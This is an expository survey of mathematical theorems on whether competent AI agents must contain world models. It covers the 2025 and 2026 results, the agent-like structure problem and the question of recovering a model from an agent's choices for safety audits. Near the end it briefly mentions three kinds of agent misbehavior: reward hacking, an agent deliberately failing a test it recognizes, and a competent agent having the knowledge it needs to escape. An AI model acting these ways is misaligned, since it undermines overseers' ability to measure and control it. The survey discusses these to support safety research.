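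But the experiment is weak evidence that a system trained without an explicit model acquires one. The agents had explicit models from the start, so recovering a model from their choices confirms only that the recovery procedure works.

### What the theorem assumes

Richens and colleagues assume deterministic policies for simplicity, but the assumption matters a great deal. Suppose the robot tosses a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons and does everything else perfectly. Exactly one of the two options will match the number of openings, so the robot succeeds half of the time, whatever *k* is. No robot can have a success rate above 100%, so this one has a δ of at most 0.5 on every either-or goal in the proof. Yet its choice of button reveals nothing about the door. If the robot is deterministic, its choices give useful information even when its δ is 0.9.

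The goals are also unusual. The theorem's language expresses "at most 15 openings in 50 pulls" as a choice among all the exact sequences of results that qualify. The two sides of the goal together contain 2⁵⁰ sequences, or about a million billion. The proof uses only a small family of these either-or goals, so the agent doesn't have to master every goal up to depth *n*. Richens and colleagues expect other families to work as well, such as the runs of luck in their experiment. But a robot could be excellent at cleaning houses without having learned to respond to instructions of this kind.

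Two further assumptions about the environment are that the agent can get from any state to any other and that it sees the full state. The first rules out irreversible accidents. If a hard pull could permanently jam the door, the robot could not count on making 50 independent attempts. As for the second, Richens and colleagues write that it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible under partial observability.

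As with the 2024 theorem, the conclusion holds however the agent became competent, which avoids much of the objection that training doesn't select for optimal systems. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. The theorem allows for model-free training methods, but it implies that any general agent they produce will have a policy that contains a model. If an environment is too complex to learn to predict, no method will produce an agent that is reliable on long tasks in it.

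### In what sense the policy contains a model

The robot's policy contains a model of the door in the sense that someone who knew all of the robot's choices could work out, to within the error bound, how often the door opens. This is possible because a competent robot would have to choose differently between the buttons if the door opened 70 percent of the time instead of 30. An investigator could build a simulator of the whole environment by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome.

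That is enough for a world model, which doesn't require a separate part for prediction. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and every history would contain the same model. Richens and colleagues say they proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan or knows anything in a stronger sense. Researchers disagree about what this implies about a network's internal structure.

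The claim is still stronger than those of the earlier theorems. A constant response counts as a model under Conant and Ashby's theorem, but a robot that always pressed the same button would fail badly at some values of *k*. The probabilities in Savage's theorem only have to fit the agent's choices, so someone could fit beliefs and a utility function to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. The 2025 theorem recovers the environment's true probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment. If the agent is instead nearly optimal according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, accurate or not.

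The procedure also needs no access to the agent's internals, so it would work on a system whose developer keeps the weights private. But it can underestimate what an agent knows. A robot might understand the door perfectly and still choose badly because of poor planning, in which case examining its network might reveal more than observing its choices.

A model recovered from an agent's goals can also contain less than one recovered from its responses to change. Suppose a switch turns on a warning light and a siren at the same moment. To achieve any goal in this setting, an agent needs to know only how likely the light and the siren are to come on together, not which one triggers the other. But if someone unscrews the bulb, the agent has to know which triggers which to predict whether the siren will still sound. Richens and colleagues combined the two theorems and concluded that adapting to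 new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

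## World-model theorems with weaker assumptions, 2026

*General agents need world models* (2025), the conference paper that proved the theorem on goals, assumes an agent that never acts at random, always sees the true state of its environment and performs well on every goal up to a certain depth. Few real systems meet all of these conditions. Between February and June 2026, six papers dropped some of them, which usually required a weaker conclusion, a new assumption or a less natural kind of goal.

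### Random choices and hidden states

A robot that chooses between the red and blue buttons by tossing a coin has a regret of up to 0.5. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that any regret below 0.5 rules out such a robot. The investigator now looks for the button that the robot presses more than half of the time. With a regret of at most 0.1, the robot must favor blue when the limit is 13 openings in 50 pulls and red when it is 15. At 14, the two options are so close that it may favor either.

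The guarantee is looser than before. For a door that opens 30 percent of the time, the bound on the error after 50 pulls is 0.11, compared with 0.07 for a robot that never acts at random. The bound grows without limit as the regret approaches 0.5. An investigator who sees only the robot's choices must also ask each question many times to learn which button it favors. Cifuentes considers the looser bound reasonable because randomized methods often require less understanding. For example, a randomized test for prime numbers needs only basic facts about arithmetic, whereas the efficient non-random test relies on deeper algebra.

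Cifuentes then extended the result to robots that see only signals of the true state, and even to robots that see the same thing everywhere. This works because the theorem's goals still refer to the true state of the door and have no time limit, and the robot can get from any state to any other. A blindfolded robot that moves at random will therefore eventually pull the door 50 times, and no robot can do better. The robot needs knowledge only for its first press of a button, which depends on how often the door opens. It may achieve the goal without finding out that it has.

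The theorem therefore covers environments with hidden states without requiring the robot to cope with them. Cifuentes points out that the theorem might fail if speed mattered, and that it does fail if goals refer only to what the robot observes. When every state looks the same, a robot can be optimal at such goals while knowing nothing about its environment.

A third result needs far fewer goals. Cifuentes used goals that offer only two sequences, such as 14 openings in a row or 50 failures in a row, instead of goals that combine a vast number of exact sequences. The 2025 experiment used a similar procedure, but Cifuentes proved that the error is at most of order (log *n*)/*n* for *n* pulls, which shrinks faster than the original 1/√*n*. If the door opens 30 percent of the time, a perfect robot aims for 14 openings rather than 50 failures, but switches to the failures when it would need 15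 openings. These two choices place the probability between 0.292 and 0.302.

However, even a perfect robot would succeed at the 14 openings only about once in 21 million attempts. Regret is measured relative to the best possible success rate, so the theorem requires the robot to nearly match this tiny rate, and successes would be too rare for anyone to confirm that by watching. The theorem also excludes robots that act at random. Alfred Harwood and two colleagues gave up generality altogether and asked how much information about the environment an optimal policy for a single goal contains.

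### Models of part of the environment

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) derives only a partial world model. A situation affords an action if the action reliably has its intended result there. For example, a situation affords picking up a block if the robot's hand is next to the block, but not if the hand is across the room. The theorem guarantees accurate predictions only for afforded actions, and it holds even if the agent fails badly at some tasks.

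Let *n* be the maximum depth of the tasks, ζ the largest acceptable shortfall in the probability of success, and δ the chance that the agent exceeds that shortfall on a given task. For any ε above zero, the error in a recovered probability reaches

½√((1 + ζ)/(*n*(1 − ζ))) + ε

with a probability of at most ρ^(*n*ε)/(1 − ρ), where ρ = 2√(δ(1 − δ)). With a depth of 100 and both ζ and δ at 0.1, the chance of an error above 0.16 is about 1.5 percent at most. The agent must still be deterministic, and its failures must be independent across tasks. Independence is doubtful, because a robot that misjudges the door when the limit is 15 openings will probably misjudge it at 16 as well.

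The paper's experiments test whether partial models make planning easier and do not involve recovering a model from an agent's choices. A large language model listed the feasible moves in a simulated block-arranging task, then predicted the results of only those moves. With three blocks, this planner finished in 5 steps on average, while a planner that considered every move never finished within 10. With seven blocks, the first planner's average reward was 0.21 and the second's was −0.84. Each average covers only four runs.

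### The betting lemma

In March 2026, Nayebi, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, published selection theorems that allow random policies and hidden states. The theorems assume only a limit on the agent's average regret over a set of tasks. The main results all depend on a lemma about a single bet.

Suppose an agent bets on whether an event will happen, and let *m* be the distance of the event's probability from one half. The better bet wins with probability 1/2 + *m* and the worse one with probability 1/2 − *m*. If the agent places the wrong bet with probability *w*, it wins with probability

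(1 − *w*)(1/2 + *m*) + *w*(1/2 − *m*) = 1/2 + *m* − 2*mw*.

The best achievable probability is 1/2 + *m*, so the agent falls short by 2*mw*. Dividing this by the best achievable value gives the regret:

δ = 2*mw*/(1/2 + *m*) = *w* × 4*m*/(1 + 2*m*).

Low regret shows what an agent knows only when the event's probability is far from 50 percent. For an event with a probability of 75 percent, *m* is 0.25 and the last fraction is 2/3, so an agent with a regret of 0.02 places the wrong bet with probability 0.03. For an event with a probability of 51 percent, the same regret allows the wrong bet 51 percent of the time, which is no better than choosing by coin toss.

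### From average regret to a world model

To recover a world model, Nayebi used the same either-or goals about the door. For each limit from 0 to 50, the investigator records the probability that the robot bets on more openings than the limit, then adds these probabilities. A perfect robot bets on "more" at the 15 limits from 0 to 14, so the total is 15. Subtracting one half and dividing by 50 gives an estimate of 0.29. A wrong bet changes the total by at most its own probability, and the lemma shows that this probability is small except at limits where the bet is close to even. The number of such limits grows only in proportion to √*n*.

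If "close to even" means a margin below 0.25, the average error over all transitions is at most

1.73/√*n* + 1.5δ̄,

plus a term proportional to 1/*n*, where δ̄ is the average regret. With 10,000 pulls and an average regret of 0.02, the two terms shown add up to about 0.05.

The second term doesn't shrink as goals get deeper, and no better estimate could remove it entirely. Suppose the robot believes that the door opens 32 percent of the time, but the true rate is 30 percent. With a very large number of pulls, it loses nearly every bet whose limit lies between 30 and 32 percent of the pulls and does as well as possible on nearly all the others. Its average regret and its error both stay at about 0.02. The 2025 theorem excludes this robot because the robot fails almost completely at some goals.

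Averaging has another drawback in large environments, because the average covers every combination of state, action and next state, including the many that never occur. With 1,000 states, the average transition probability is 1 in 1,000. A robot could always bet that the transition in question is rare, then wander at random until it has made all the attempts, and its average regret would be only about 0.001. The theorem correctly implies that the average error is small, but the robot's choices contain no information about where its actions lead. Nayebi's theorems for hidden states require a mix of bets that defeats such constant policies, but this theorem does not.

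### What would have happened otherwise

The recovered probabilities describe what will happen if the agent takes an action, but they don't determine what would have happened if it had acted differently. The computer scientist Judea Pearl places such counterfactual questions one level higher in his hierarchy of causal questions.

Suppose a robot faces a door with two levers, and a hidden mechanism tosses a coin before each pull. In the first design, the coin determines whether the door will open, whichever lever the robot pulls. In the second, it determines which lever will work. Each lever opens the door half the time in both designs, so a perfect robot has no reason to behave differently between them. But if the robot pulls the left lever and the door opens, the right lever would also have opened it in the first design but not in the second.

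Nayebi used an example to prove that even exact knowledge of what actions will do doesn't generally determine what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, except in environments where each action has only one possible result. In other environments, an investigator who wants to know whether a robot could have avoided an accident by acting differently needs more than the model that these theorems recover.

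### Bets about hidden states

Richens and colleagues had left open what an agent must learn about variables it can't see. Nayebi answers in terms of predictions about what the agent will observe. A test consists of a fixed sequence of actions and a set of possible observations. The agent bets on whether its observations will fall in that set, and the environment then carries out the actions. The predictive state is the list of probabilities for all the tests, given everything the agent has seen and done so far (its history).

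The betting lemma applies directly. If half of the tests have a margin of at least 0.25, an average regret of 0.02 limits wrong bets on those tests to 6 percent.

But even perfect bets don't determine the predictive state. Suppose a door is either locked for good or unlocked for good, and the robot hasn't tried it yet. In one building, such doors are unlocked 60 percent of the time, and in another, 90 percent. In both buildings, the best bet on any test is the one that wins if the door is unlocked. A perfect robot therefore makes the same bets in both, and an investigator can't tell from those bets whether the figure is 60 or 90 percent. Asking the robot to bet on 50 pulls of the door doesn't help, because every pull has the same result. Nayebi proved the general point with a four-state environment of this kind.

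The remedy is to vary the odds. The agent now chooses between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances of 5 percent, 15 percent and so on up to 95 percent. A perfect robot prefers the door to six of them in the first building and to nine in the second, which recovers both probabilities. With *K* evenly spaced lotteries, the mean squared error is at most

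2δ̄ + 1/(4*K*²).

This closely resembles the forecaster's situation in the gooder regulator theorem. The forecaster loses *d*²/2 per bet when a probability is wrong by *d*, which explains the 2δ̄ in Nayebi's bound. Nayebi's theorem thus gives the bound for imperfect forecasters that Wentworth's lacked. It is a weak constraint, though, because an average regret of 0.02 still allows a typical error of about 0.2, enough to confuse a 50 percent chance of rain with a 70 percent chance.

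A further theorem recovers the rules by which predictions change after each action and observation, provided that these rules are linear. It requires very low regret. With five basic tests, two actions and two observations, for example, the average regret must be 0.001 or less, even if the investigator can find five histories that each make one test certain and rule out the other four.

### What memory must keep apart

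Nayebi's memory theorem has a simpler proof and needs no lotteries. Suppose two corridors end at doors that look identical. One door opens 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent. If the robot's memory is in the same state at both doors, it bets on "open" with the same probability at both, so it wins half of its bets on average. A robot that remembers which corridor it took can win 75 percent. The forgetful robot's regret is

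1 − 0.5/0.75 = 1/3.

If cases like this make up a share *q* of the evaluation, the average regret is at least *q*/3. With an average regret of 0.02, the robot can therefore confuse such histories in at most 6 percent of cases.

The theorem requires only that the two histories leave different traces, although Nayebi describes it as requiring "belief-like memory". A recording of everything the robot has seen would be enough, even if it contained no probabilities. The theorem also treats memory as whatever information about the past the policy depends on, so investigators would still have to locate that information in a real network, as they would with the gooder regulator theorem.

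These results count as selection theorems by Wentworth's definition, but they do not show that training produces low regret on the tests in question, which must be assumed separately.

### Modularity, regimes and shared representations

The corollary on modularity applies the memory theorem to tests that fall into groups. Suppose half of an animal's tests concern temperature and half concern terrain. If its average regret is 0.02 overall, its average regret within either group is at most 0.04, so its memory can confuse opposite cases in at most 12 percent of that group's tests. Its memory must therefore preserve the distinctions that matter for both temperature and terrain.

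The animal doesn't have to store temperature and firmness separately. It could code the four combinations of warm or cold and firm or soft as the numbers 1 to 4, with every neuron responding to all four numbers. This code preserves every distinction, yet no part of the animal deals with temperature alone. The corollary also holds for any division of the tests into groups, including a random one, so it can't predict which modules a system will have. Nayebi's term, "informational modularity", is accurate only in this narrow sense. The 2022 project's question of when systems develop separate parts remains open.

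Another corollary is that an agent's memory must register hidden conditions that reverse the best bet, such as whether food is scarce. Nayebi compares the variables that register these conditions to functional building blocks of emotion, but makes no claim about feelings. The comparison goes well beyond the proof, because a mood affects many kinds of behavior at once, while a single bit recording whether food is scarce would satisfy the corollary even if it affected only the bets in question.

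The last corollary is close to Wentworth's hope that different minds will arrive at the same abstractions. If two agents' regret on the same tests approaches zero, and neither agent's memory draws distinctions that the tests don't require, then both memories divide histories in the same way. An investigator could then translate either memory into the other. This result depends heavily on the second condition. A robot that also remembers the color of every door violates it, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a network will forget such details. Nayebi reports no experiments, so the paper doesn't show how closely these results describe trained networks.

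### An experiment on memory

Yamin, Deka and colleagues proved a memory theorem for ordinary actions in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (June 2026) and tried out the idea on trained agents. Their agent doesn't know which of several versions of an environment it is in. If every good policy for two of the versions passes through the same state, but the two versions require different actions there, an agent that is nearly optimal in both must arrive at that state with different memories in each. For example, suppose the wrong action reduces the total reward by 0.5 and the agent falls short of the optimum by 0.1 in each version. Ignoring any discount for delay, someone who saw only the agent's memory could identify which of the two versions it was in at least 80 percent of the time.

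In the experiment, a corridor leads to a fork with one arm going up and one going down. The agent knows which end it has to reach, but in half the episodes the up and down controls are swapped. The table gives success rates after 5,000 training episodes, averaged over eight runs.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Last three positions and the actions between them | 88% |
| Recurrent network, positions only | 75% |
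| Recurrent network, positions and actions | 78% |
| No memory, but sees whether the controls are swapped | 100% |
| Recurrent network that sees whether the controls are swapped | 78% |

Yamin and colleagues then tried to infer the state of the controls from the agents' internal activity at the fork. On the first visit, accuracy was 48 percent, no better than chance. On later visits, after the agent had tried an arm, accuracy was 97 to 100 percent for the agents with memory and 50 percent for the one without.

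The first-visit figure is a problem for the theorem, which compares the agent with the best policy for each version. The best policy takes the correct arm immediately, but an agent that can't see the state of the controls has to try an arm first. The theorem implies that an agent whose memory is the same in both versions when it first reaches the fork can't be nearly optimal in both. The experiment therefore supports the general idea, but in a case where the theorem's premise of near-optimality doesn't hold.

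The success rates also illustrate the objection that training does not produce the best possible system. An agent without memory could succeed half the time by always committing to an arm, but training produced one that often dithered at the fork. One recurrent network received the state of the controls in its input, yet did no better than the network that had to remember it.

A second theorem in the paper states that an investigator can decode the effects of actions from the agent's memory if that memory is sufficient to predict the value of many one-step goals. Those values are themselves predictions about the next state, so the premise is close to the conclusion, and Yamin and colleagues don't derive the premise from good performance. In the experiment, a decoder trained on the memory of the positions-only recurrent network predicted the next position at the fork with an error of 17 percent,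 compared with 46 percent for always guessing the most frequent position.

### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubted that any realistic agent is good at every goal. Suppose a robot succeeds at a task 90 percent as often as the best possible robot, and approaches the task the same way each time. It will complete the task 22 times in a row only about 10 percent as often as the best robot (0.9²²). Its regret therefore exceeds any fixed limit once goals are deep enough. This is a problem for the 2025 bound, which shrinks to zero only if regret stays below a fixed limit as goals get deeper.

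Lu and colleagues therefore examined one transition at a time. The robot chooses between getting exactly *r* openings in *n* pulls and getting exactly *r* + 1. A perfect robot prefers the smaller number once (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1) exceeds the true probability *P*. For a door that opens 30 percent of the time and 50 pulls, the switch comes at *r* = 15, which places *P* between 15/51 and 16/51. For an imperfect robot that passes the test described below, the error is at most

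1/(2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ*P*(1 − *P*)/(1 − 2δ).

With a δ of 0.01, this comes to 0.012, while the 2025 bound for the same number of pulls is 0.065. But the second term doesn't shrink with more pulls, so with a δ of 0.1, the 2025 bound becomes tighter after about 290 pulls.

The method requires a deterministic robot that sees the full state, and an investigator who already knows each transition's true probability or has a good estimate of it. The algorithm works out which probabilities are consistent with the robot's choices and certifies a transition only if the true value is among them. Certified transitions therefore have low error largely because of this filter. The need to know the true probabilities limits the method to audits in a simulator or another well-measured setting, where it could identify the parts of an environment that a robot understands.

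Lu and colleagues argue that some outside reference is unavoidable, because behavior alone can't distinguish a wrong model from poor planning. They prove that any imagined environment in which a poor performer would look competent must differ somewhere from the real one, though the guaranteed difference is small. Suppose an agent achieves goals of depth 100 less than half the time, when a perfect agent would always achieve them. In any environment where the agent's regret would be at most 0.1, the probability that some action leads to some group of next states must differ from the real probability by at least 0.002. The difference for any single next state can be smaller, because the mismatch may be spread over many of them.

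In an experiment with 20 states, agents planned with models they had built from 4,000 random steps. With 100 pulls, only 7.3 percent of the sampled transitions passed at δ = 0.01, and 29.2 percent passed at δ = 0.1. In a maze with 625 cells, agents reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both objects were at certified transitions, but they often got stuck in loops when the task involved a pen and paper at uncertified transitions.

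The results from an Atari-based environment are harder to reconcile with the theorem. At a δ of 0.01, the average error of the recovered probabilities rose from 0.028 with 10 pulls to 0.053 with 100, although the theorem's upper bound on the error at 100 pulls is 0.008 for any certified transition.

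## Whether the theorems reach large or dangerous systems

Richens and colleagues tried out their 2025 theorem in an environment with 20 states. Any agent working on real computer systems or in real buildings faces more states than anyone could list. People who doubt that the theorems matter for safety can point to this gap or argue that the conclusions would be too weak at any scale.

### Counting the questions

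To recover a full model in the 2025 setting, an investigator repeats the either-or test for every combination of state, action and next state. As Nayebi notes, the number of test goals is on the order of

*n*|A||S|²,

where *n* is the number of attempts in each goal, |A| the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With *n* = 100, an environment with 20 states and 5 actions needs 200,000 goals. One with a million states and 5 actions needs 5 × 10¹⁴. At a million questions a second, that would take about 16 years.

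Most of the 16 years comes from assuming that the investigator tries every limit on the number of successes in turn. Richens and colleagues point out that a binary search, which halves the range with each question, is much quicker. It finds the switching point in about 7 questions instead of 100, which cuts the time to about 13 months.

The investigator can also ask about many next states at once, because the theorem's goals may refer to a group of states. The investigator asks how often the result lies in one half of the million states, then in one half of that half, and so on. This finds each possible result in about 20 steps. If each action in each state has at most five possible results, as in the paper's experiment, the whole model takes at most about 3.5 billion questions, or an hour at the same speed. Like the original method, this one would miss very rare results.

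An investigator with one specific concern needs far fewer questions. For example, finding out how often a certain command switches off an alarm takes about seven questions, however many states the environment has. Nayebi's method for hidden states, which compares each prediction with a series of lotteries, has the same advantage. Nayebi suggests that this method might be used to study the most advanced agents in open-ended, real-world settings.

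### What size does to the premise

The 2025 theorem holds for any finite number of states, but its premise becomes harder to meet as the environment grows. A control panel with 100 switches has 2¹⁰⁰ settings, or about 10³⁰. If every setting behaved in its own way, no computer could store what each action does in each one. An agent can be competent with such a panel only if the panel has regularities, such as each switch affecting a single lamp. When an agent can't learn in advance how its environment works, Richens and colleagues expect it to need to keep learning as it acts, which it can do no faster than it can try things out.

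Very detailed states cause a different problem. If a state is a camera image, any particular next image has a probability close to zero, so an estimate of zero is accurate but useless. The investigator has to group the images into events such as "the door is open", and the theorem doesn't show how to choose the groups. Wentworth turned to this problem, the problem of abstraction, in 2021.

Checking that the agent is competent takes the most work. An investigator can read the agent's first choice quickly, but has to let the agent finish to learn whether it does well at the goal. If a robot needs 50 steps to get back to the door after each pull, a goal with 100 pulls takes 5,000 steps, and estimating the success rate from 100 trials takes 500,000. Doing this for 3.5 billion goals would take nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ steps.

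Nayebi's theorems provide the best reply, because they require only low average regret, which an investigator can estimate from a random sample of goals. Testing a thousand goals would take 500 million steps, which is feasible in a simulator but not with a physical robot. Richens and colleagues argue that it is safer to assume competence than a world model, because people can measure competence. But their theorem assumes competence at its own test goals, which good results on ordinary tasks don't establish.

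Testing the method on a language-model agent would be more informative than another small simulation. Khetarpal and colleagues used a language model, but only for planning. Unlike the 2025 experiment, a convincing test would use an agent trained without an explicit model, in software whose failure rates the researchers had set. It would also have to guard against an agent that recognizes the test and chooses badly on purpose, because deliberate mistakes would look like ignorance.

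### The agent-like structure problem

The objection that the conclusions are too weak concerns what is inside a system. *Agent structure problem*, a page by the research group of Alex Altair, who works on the foundations of agency, reports that Scott Garrabrant wrote a short post in 2019 on whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. In 2022 Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a theorem that would settle a version of the question. That September, Wentworth explained in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) what he would accept as a solution.

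The premise is that a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of their possible states, as engineers on Earth do when they land a probe at a chosen spot on Mars. The desired conclusion is that the system very probably contains a world model and a search process, and that this probability approaches 1 as the system gets larger or the selection gets stronger. The search process must accept many different goals and return a plan for each. The world model must take in observations and answer the search process's queries. Each must be a nearly isolated part that exchanges information with the rest of the system only through these inputs and outputs.

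Wentworth would give no credit for a proof that a system merely behaves as if it had such parts. He also ruled out proofs that assume an environment with no hidden state, or one with few enough states to list. The 2025 theorem fails his test because it concerns an agent's choices and assumes the agent sees everything. Nayebi's memory theorem allows hidden state, but a thoroughly tangled network could satisfy it.

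Wentworth set a higher standard for a disproof than for a proof, because a disproof has to cover every mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, while a proof may use any one of them. Alex Flint, another alignment researcher, suggested some physical counterexamples in the comments. A virus can make a whole population cough, and a simple program can wait a day and then use a security flaw to take over computers across the internet, yet neither makes plans. Adam Jermyn replied that neither is robust, because immune systems adapt and engineers patch flaws, whereas an agent would look for another flaw. This is a fair answer, but it depends heavily on the meaning of "robustly", and the argument is circular if only systems that can replan count as robust.

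Flint's other argument is harder to answer. Suppose a journey takes 20 minutes on a clear road and 40 in a traffic jam, and the evidence makes a clear road three times as likely as a jam. If the penalty for a wrong estimate grows with the square of the error, the best time to allow is 25 minutes. An agent with separate parts first works out that the road is 75 percent likely to be clear, then uses that probability to calculate the 25 minutes.

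A second agent starts with any guess. It repeatedly imagines one of the two roads at random and moves its guess a little toward 20 or 40, giving the clear road three times the weight because it fits the evidence better. The guess settles close to 25, but the agent never stores the 75 percent. Flint argued that any agent with separate modeling and planning can be turned into one that mixes them like this and eventually reaches the same plan. Good performance alone therefore can't imply separate parts.

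The tangled version generally needs more computation, so Flint thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version must keep the two apart. One of Flint's examples supports the idea. A computer sends out simple robots each day, then builds more of the ones that did best. It is hard to say where this process keeps a world model. Engineers then speed it up by training a model to predict how well each design will do and searching for designs with good predictions. The faster process has a separate model and search. But Flint suspected that this separation was only one of several ways to organize information for action.

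### Lookup tables

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) describes an AI Safety Camp team's attempt to state that problem precisely. Their working hypothesis was that an agent consists of a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values. They hoped to find a function that would give the minimum amount of agent structure a network could have, given its size, running time and performance. Altair would have found a disproof as exciting as a proof, but he wrote that the team had no theorem or even a conjecture, because they had not yet defined most of the terms.

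The standard counterexample is a lookup table that lists an action for every possible sequence of observations. For a limited time, such a table can copy any agent's behavior, yet it has no parts that model, plan or value anything. Altair proposed to exclude such tables by limiting size. If there are 10 possible observations, a table that covers 20 steps needs at least 10²⁰ rows, whereas a program that plans stays the same length however long it runs.

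Alfred Harwood, a member of the team, calculated how small a table can be in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025). Suppose that a program has given the right outputs for *D* inputs, and that all the inputs and outputs are different. A table would need 2*D* distinct entries, and even the most efficient code takes at least

2*D* log₂(2*D*)

bits to store them. A program of a million bits that has passed about 31,400 such tests is therefore too small to be a table.

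The required number of tests grows with the size of the system. By this formula, a network with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each could store about 200 billion pairs, far more than anyone would check by hand. But Harwood's bound covers the worst case, in which the table happens to contain exactly the inputs that the tester chose. If the tester instead picks an input at random from 10²⁰ possibilities after the table is finished, a table with 200 billion rows would contain it only about once in 500 million tries. As long as the answers are hard to guess, a few correct ones would make it very unlikely that even a very large system is purely a table.

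The result rules out a table but leaves many other programs possible, and Harwood called it a "very weak!" selection theorem. The program may compute a function that agrees with the expected one only on the tested inputs. It may also combine calculation with a table, for instance by finding a number's last digit and then looking up that digit's square in a ten-row list. One commenter thought that, when predicting what a program will do, its specific algorithm nearly always matters more than whether the program is a table.

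A short program that performs well need not be an agent either. In Altair's example, following the left-hand wall leads to the end of any maze without loops. This rule takes one line to write and uses no map. A theorem about agent structure therefore needs environments varied enough that simple rules fail, as well as a limit on program size.

### Chess endgames

Chess endgame tables are a real example of the problem. They list the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left, and programs that use them play those positions better than any human. In a discussion about networks trained to play Othello, one commenter observed that these tables contain no recognizable world model or chess concepts. The programmers used some model of the game to compute the tables, but nobody needed it once the tables were finished.

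The example doesn't fit perfectly, because the tables usually store results rather than moves. A program that uses one still has to compute which moves are legal and what positions they lead to, which requires a world model, though one that covers only a single move ahead.

A limit on size would exclude the tables, because the program that computes them is far shorter. That program contains the rules of chess and a search, as Altair's hypothesis predicts. But people keep the tables because looking up an answer is faster than working it out, so selection for speed can favor a design that selection for compactness would remove. The commenter expected something similar in AI. Large general models would probably keep most of their knowledge about the world, because nobody trains them on one task long enough to remove it. A small, fast controller trained to imitate such a model would lack much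 of the knowledge that its task didn't require, so safety researchers might be unable to examine or use that knowledge.

The 2025 theorem applies only to agents that can pursue many different goals, so endgame tables don't contradict it. A table is computed for one goal, winning, and is little help to a player who wants to move the king to a particular corner.

### What one optimal policy reveals

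*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much information a policy that is optimal for just one reward contains about its environment. The environment has *n* states and *m* actions, and the policy assigns one action to each state.

Suppose a robot moves between two rooms and has two possible actions in each, which gives it four possible policies. An observer starts out treating every possible environment, meaning every set of transition probabilities, as equally likely. In almost every environment, exactly one of the four policies earns the most reward. Swapping the effects of the two actions in a room turns an environment where one action is best into an equally likely one where the other is best, so each policy is optimal in exactly a quarter of the environments. Learning which policy is optimal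 therefore leaves the observer with a quarter of the possibilities, which amounts to 2 bits of information.

In general there are *mⁿ* policies, so the optimal one provides

log₂(*mⁿ*) = *n* log₂ *m*

bits. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. The environment has 5 × 20 × 19 = 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so the policy provides about one-fortieth of a bit for each. With a million states, it provides less than a millionth of a bit for each.

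A policy of this kind can provide at most 46 bits, because that is enough to write down 20 choices among 5 actions. Harwood and colleagues proved that in an optimal policy, every one of those bits is information about the environment. Their result also uses ordinary rewards, which are much more natural than the either-or goals of the 2025 theorem.

But 46 bits are not enough to predict what the environment will do. The policy shows which action is best in each state, but not how likely that action is to succeed. So for a system with a single goal, the theorem supports the objection that the conclusions are weak. The figure is also the same for every non-constant reward and any planning horizon. A policy that plans for the distant future provides exactly as much information as one that considers only the next step, provided that the shortsighted one might start in any state. The amount of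 information therefore can't be used to tell whether a system plans ahead, although the two policies contain different information.

The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent observes fully, a reward that depends only on the state, and an exactly optimal policy that uses neither memory nor randomness. It also assumes that the observer has no prior reason to favor one action over another. This last condition matters in practice, because an observer who already gives braking a 90 percent chance of being the better of two actions gains an average of 0.47 bits from learning which is optimal, instead of 1. Harwood and colleagues leave random policies, memory, hidden states and imperfect performance to future work, and they make no claim about the form the information takes inside an agent.

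### What a safety argument needs

Richens and colleagues make the strongest case that the theorems are useful for safety. Many safety proposals require an accurate model of the environment, for example to check a plan before an AI carries it out. People may lack such a model where the AI knows more than they do. Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant better than its engineers. The theorem guarantees that if the agent is competent enough at the test goals, the engineers can work out from its choices how often opening a valve leads to dangerous pressure. The model recovered this way also becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at long tasks, where Richens and colleagues expect reward hacking (scoring well in ways the designers did not intend) to become an important concern. They call for methods that work at larger scale.

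Their theorem also implies that developers can't rely on ignorance to keep a general agent harmless. An accurate world model is enough, in principle, to work out a good policy for any well-defined goal in the same environment. A robot that passes the tests on every door in a building has the information it needs to get out, even if nobody trained it to leave. This result applies to dangerous systems regardless of how they store what they know.

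Whether the robot will try to leave depends on its goal, which the 2025 theorem assumes the investigator already knows. A robot that follows instructions for their own sake would press the same buttons as one that follows them to win approval, so the investigator would recover the same model from both. After recovering the model, the investigator might try to infer what the robot wants by watching what it does when nobody has given it a goal. This is inverse reinforcement learning, and Richens and colleagues note that it can fully determine the reward only if the investigator knows the optimal policy in several environments.

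Under their assumptions, Harwood and colleagues prove that for any reward, each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. So someone who sees an optimal policy but knows nothing about the environment learns nothing about which reward it maximizes. Shah expected in 2021 that no theorem would derive a catastrophe from intelligence alone, and none has so far.

Engineers who wanted to change a system's goals would also need to know where it stores them. *Defining agents*, another page by Altair's group, describes the hope for a formal criterion for whether an AI system contains an agent, and where. Applying it would probably involve finding the parts that represent the world model and values, which could help with Wentworth's plan to retarget the search. None of the theorems provides such a criterion.

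The theorems also do not determine how a system will behave on tasks unlike the ones used to test it. Nayebi states that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test. *Behavior versus structure*, also by Altair's group, gives this as the reason to care about internal structure. It argues that agent-like behavior on some inputs may not carry over to others, but that a system with agent-like structure would behave like an agent in general. The latter claim seems too strong, since a system with separate parts for its model and its search can still have a model that is wrong about unfamiliar situations, and might then pursue its goal persistently and fail.

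In the comments on his post about lookup tables, Harwood suggested that if researchers knew which kinds of performance tend to produce agent-like structure, developers could avoid selecting for them, even when the behavior looks harmless in testing. Developers would not have to find that structure inside a network, but they would first need a theorem that connects performance to structure.
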